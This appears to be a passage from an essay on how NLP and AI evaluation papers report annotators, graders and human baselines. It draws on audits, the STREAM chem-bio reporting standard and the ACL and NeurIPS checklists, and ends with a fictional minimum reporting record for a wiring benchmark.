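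The check leaves out the most confusing papers. The researchers started with 61 and dropped 20, either because the coders could not agree on how many tasks a paper contained or because it seemed to contain more than three. The model matched the settled answer on annotators' training 87.5% of the time, but on their level of expertise only 53.1% of the time. People did no better, at 52.1%, so much of the difficulty probably lies in how the papers are written.

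For each task the researchers calculated a reporting score. If $A_t$ is the set of details that apply to task $t$, and $R_t$ is the set of those that the authors reported, the score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Ten details count for every task, including recruitment, training, pay and the number of items. Others count only where they are relevant, so agreement between annotators does not count when there was only one. If the task involves subjective or social judgements, five details about the annotators' background also count: age, gender, country of origin, country of residence and political orientation. For example, if one hired expert labels some texts and the paper reports five of the ten general details, it scores 50%. The same paper would score 33% if the texts were hateful posts and it reported nothing about the expert's background.

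The score weights every detail equally, and for some details it does not separate "not reported" from "not done". For example, the coding rules give the same "no" to authors who state that they gave no training and to authors who never mention training. A low score is therefore a reason to ask the authors questions, but only weak evidence about the quality of their labels.

### What authors leave out

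Authors usually report how they organised the work. They gave the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks, the annotators' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They much less often reported what a reader needs to judge the labels. Only 34.1% of tasks had published guidelines that would let somebody repeat the work. Authors described the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of tasks and mentioned training for 18.7%.

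The figure for expertise is too high. The form had an option for tasks that need no special knowledge, and the audit counts those tasks as reported even if the authors wrote nothing about expertise. Of the 2,667 tasks, 1,061 are in this group. Authors described their annotators' expertise for 1,245 tasks, which is 47% of the total and 78% of the tasks that might need special knowledge.

Another rule inflates the education figures. The model had to mark education as reported whenever it classed the annotators as highly expert, which would account for 855 of the 1,064 tasks marked this way.

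Among tasks that used crowdworkers, the share with reported screening rose from about half in 2018–2021 to about two-thirds in 2022–2025. The share of all tasks with reported screening of crowdworkers fell from 24.3% to 17.9% over the same periods because crowdsourcing became much rarer.

The keyword search may also have made the reporting rates too high, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn. Authors who mention human evaluation in an abstract probably describe it more fully than authors who don't. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their sample with 3,000 randomly drawn papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 contained annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points. The largest gaps were 16 points in one direction and 18 in the other, so the search did not push every figure the same way. The audit covers only natural language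 processing, which leaves out most benchmarks for images, medicine and biology.

None of the 26 categories covers consent, ethics review or warnings about content. The closest figures come from Shmueli and colleagues, who found that 2% of papers from 2015–2020 that used crowdworkers mentioned ethics review.

### Graders and human baselines

In every year of the audit, tasks that built a dataset had higher reporting scores than tasks in which people assessed model outputs. Papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control for the assessment tasks. Scores for human baselines fell in between. The purpose of a task was a much better predictor of whether papers reported such details than the year of publication.

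One reason may be that a dataset is the main contribution of the paper that introduces it, while a human evaluation often takes up a single table in a paper about a model. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suggest that authors who grade outputs themselves may not always say so. That would be a serious omission, because those authors usually know which system they hope will win.

*HumanVQA* audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text and found 49 human baselines. For 28 of these, the report gave a score but not the number of people who produced it. Only one report gave the screen resolution. *HumanVQA* calls this a gap in documentation and does not infer that the studies were careless.

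They also tested how much the missing details could matter. A hundred people online answered questions about 960 images under several viewing conditions. Participants were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second.

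The 14-point gap exaggerates the doubt about ordinary baselines, because benchmark developers are unlikely to flash images for 80 milliseconds. The result for V*, a benchmark of small details in large images, is more worrying. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but people in the new study reached only 60.6% under the best condition. The two studies used different selections of questions and answer formats, and people in the new one could not zoom in. Without a full record of the original procedure, nobody can tell how much each difference contributed.

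Companies that test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons rely heavily on comparisons with experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests, developed with advice from 23 people in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

To earn half a point for a human baseline, a company must report how many people took part and their qualifications. It must give their field and their level of education or experience, not just call them experts. To earn a full point, it must also describe how it recruited them, including anything likely to skew the sample. The researchers' model answer, for example, discloses that 13 of the 15 experts are based in the United States. Other criteria cover the human scores and their margins of error, any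 differences between the test that people took and the one the model took, and how the company got people to do their best. A company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

The standard has similar criteria for human graders. The company should report how many graders there were, their qualifications and any institution they belong to, how it recruited and trained them, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed.

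The model report itself must include these details, even if the benchmark's developers published them elsewhere. A company may withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only reporting, so a company could get full marks for a badly designed test as long as readers could see the flaws. The criteria for graders and baselines leave out pay and consent, so they help readers judge whether the experts were qualified but provide little information about how the company treated those experts.

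### What conferences ask authors

ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for the main natural language processing conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist when they submit a paper. Five of its questions concern annotators and other human participants:

- Did the authors report the full instructions, including any warnings about risks?
- Did they report how they recruited and paid people, and discuss whether the pay was adequate where those people live? The guidance also asks how they estimated the time and decided that the wage was fair.
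- Did they discuss whether and how they obtained consent, for example by explaining in the instructions how they would use the data?
- Did an ethics board approve the work or find it exempt?
- Did they report the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics?

None of these five questions covers screening, training, verification or agreement, so an author can answer yes to all of them without giving any evidence that the annotators could do the job.

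The NeurIPS *Paper Checklist* has one question on instructions and pay, and another on risks, whether participants knew about them, and ethics approval. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS also tells authors to respect the minimum hourly rate "in the region where the work is carried out", whereas the older wording refers to the data collector's country. Authors whose institution has no ethics process can use an informal equivalent.

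Neither organisation treats an honest "no" as a reason to reject a paper. ACL Rolling Review asks authors who answer "no" to justify it, and rejects submissions without review only if the authors systematically fail to answer relevant questions. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tell reviewers they can mention an incomplete checklist to the editor, but that it does not justify a full ethics review. This leniency is sensible because a strict rule would reward authors who answer "yes" too readily, but it also means that authors face little penalty for poor reporting.

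Publishing checklists may add some pressure to report on annotators. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences appear with their completed checklists. For datasets, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) requests a machine-readable file with information on responsible use, and reviewers will flag submissions without it. If such files came to include details of annotators, auditors could count them without paying to run a model over whole papers.

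### Whether the 2022 checklist helped

ACL Rolling Review introduced its checklist in December 2021, for papers that would appear from 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting then improved by fitting an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. In simplified form, the model is

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 P + \beta_3\, t P$$

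$S$ is the reporting score, $t$ is the number of years since 2022 (negative for earlier years), and $P$ is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on. $\beta_1$ is the trend before the checklist, $\beta_2$ is any jump in 2022, and $\beta_3$ is any change in the trend afterwards. If the checklist had worked well, $\beta_2$ or $\beta_3$ should be clearly positive.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and took a modest step up in 2022, but then they improved more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain. This does not prove that the checklist failed, and there are several possible explanations:

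- Good practice may already have been spreading. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* describes the ACL checklist as largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, so some authors probably knew the questions before 2022.
- The mix of tasks changed. Evaluations of model outputs grew quickly after 2022, and their authors report less. But scores levelled off at about the same time for dataset building too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.
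- The conferences became more alike. EMNLP already had high scores, and ACL and NAACL were catching up before 2022. Afterwards all three levelled off at similar scores, so the checklist may have helped to standardise reporting.
- Averages over all tasks may hide gains in some kinds of study and losses in others.

The test also assumes that the earlier rise would have continued in a straight line, which it could not do forever because the score cannot exceed 100%. It also had no comparison group of conferences without a checklist.

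The score also includes many details that aren't on the checklist. The table shows how reporting changed for some details that are on the checklist and some that aren't.

| Detail | Tasks with it reported, 2018–2021 | Tasks with it reported, 2022–2025 | Asked for in the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% | Yes |
| Usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | Yes |
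| Source of annotators | 86.9% | 91.7% | Yes |
| Age of annotators | 0.8% | 7.3% | Yes, as basic demographics |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | No |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% | No |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | No |
| Annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% | No |
| Filtering of finished labels | 28.1% | 23.9% | No |

Reporting of pay and guidelines improved most, and the only details reported less often are ones the checklist omits. This is consistent with authors reporting what they are asked for. But reporting of the number of annotators rose almost as much, although the checklist doesn't ask for it, and four-year averages cannot separate the checklist's effect from a trend that had already begun.

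### Boilerplate, privacy and the burden on small teams

One objection to longer reporting rules is that authors will meet them with stock phrases. The sentence "all annotators gave informed consent" is enough for a "yes" on consent, and authors can copy it from paper to paper. Some authors write even less. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026) answered only the question on limitations in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with their survey of language technology for social good, and left the others blank. Most of those questions probably did not apply to a survey, but the form has a "not applicable" option, and the question on potential risks is meant for every submission.

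The best way to avoid stock phrases is to ask for particulars. McCaslin and colleagues removed vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, and instead ask specific questions, such as whether somebody independent reviewed the answer key. A team can still lie about a number, but others can compare that number with the rest of the paper.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists 25 questions for developers who use crowdworkers, from the wording of the task to the maintenance of the finished dataset. Some call for an explanation rather than a number, such as what developers assumed about annotators, whose views they sought or screened out, and whether annotators can withdraw their data later. The paper's worked example is an invented benchmark of 20,000 tweets, whose developers state that they excluded anyone who failed to label several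 plainly toxic tweets as toxic. Readers then know that the labels leave out people who would have disagreed with the developers on those tweets.

Privacy is a stronger objection. Haber and colleagues describe their 14 annotators thoroughly, and several of the ethnic or regional groups they list have only one member. Someone who knows the team could probably recognise those people, although the description does not link their ethnicity to their age or gender. Díaz and colleagues warn of the same risk, and McCaslin and colleagues let companies leave out whatever would identify a grader.

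How much a developer discloses about annotators should depend on what they label. An electrician's age and politics do not help readers judge an answer about fuse ratings, so the developer has no reason to collect them. For a benchmark of offensive jokes, readers need to know whose reactions the labels record. The developer can publish totals for each trait separately, merge very small groups, and tell annotators beforehand what it will publish. With five annotators, even these totals may reveal too much, but the developer can say that five people are too few to represent a population.

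The burden on small teams is easier to reduce. Most of the facts are already in the team's messages and payment records, and when McCaslin and colleagues wrote model answers to their own criteria, many needed only a few sentences. ACL advises authors to fill in its checklist during the project, so that it is ready when they submit. The harder part is measuring things the team would not otherwise have measured, such as agreement or the time per item. A small team can write "not measured", which reduces the reader's confidence only on that point. However, a team that doesn't know how long the work took can't know what it paid per hour.

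### A minimum record

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that authors report recruitment, numbers of annotators and items, annotators per item, training, language proficiency, expertise, pay, quality control and access to the guidelines for every annotation task. The record below adds verification, use of AI, consent and ethics review. It describes WireCheck, a fictional benchmark of 300 multiple-choice questions about household wiring in Britain, built by a university team.

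Entries such as "none" and "not checked" show readers that the team did not do something, rather than forgot to mention it. Readers can also check the figures against one another. For example, a checker who spends five minutes on each of 180 answers works for 15 hours, which comes to £450 at £30 an hour.

| | Writing questions | Checking questions | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 electricians | 4 other electricians | 12 other electricians; a 13th stopped early |
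| Work | 60 drafts each, 360 in all | 180 answers each; two people answered every draft without seeing the reference answer | 50 questions each; two people per question |
| Time and pay per person | 15 hours, £450 | 15 hours, £450 | 2.5 hours, £75 |
| Recruitment | Trade association newsletter | Trade association newsletter | Notices at two wholesalers |
| Qualification | Five years' work; on a public register | Five years' work; on a public register | One year's work; on a public register |
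| Screening | None | Ten-question test, £15; 4 of 7 people scored at least 8 | None |
| Verification | Register entry; photo ID on a video call | Register entry; photo ID on a video call | Register entry; photo ID at the door |
| English | Fluent, judged on the call | Fluent, judged on the call | Not checked |
| Training | One-hour call, £30 | 20 practice drafts, £50 | Five practice questions, 15 minutes, unpaid |
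| Use of AI models | Allowed for wording; two writers used one | Forbidden; nobody monitored it | Forbidden; supervised room |
| Told beforehand | Hours, pay, number of items, plans to publish, and the name and access rights of the AI company that paid | The same | The same, and that the paper would give only group scores |
| Consent | Signed form, sent two days ahead | Signed form, sent two days ahead | Signed form on the day |
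| Stopping early | Pay for hours worked; nobody stopped | Pay for hours worked; nobody stopped | Pay for time spent; £30 to the person who left after an hour |
| Ethics review | Not sought; the university treats this as contract work | Not sought, for the same reason | Approved by the university's committee |
| Demographics | Not collected | Not collected | Not collected |
| Guidelines | Published with the dataset | Published with the dataset | Published with the dataset |
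| Result | 300 questions kept and 60 dropped | Kappa of 0.73 between checkers; 270 drafts passed at once, and discussion repaired 30 | Mean score 78% (95% interval 74% to 82%) |
| Remaining errors | An outside electrician solved 100 of the 300 final questions and found 3 wrong answers (95% interval 1% to 8%) | The same audit | Scores include the faulty questions |
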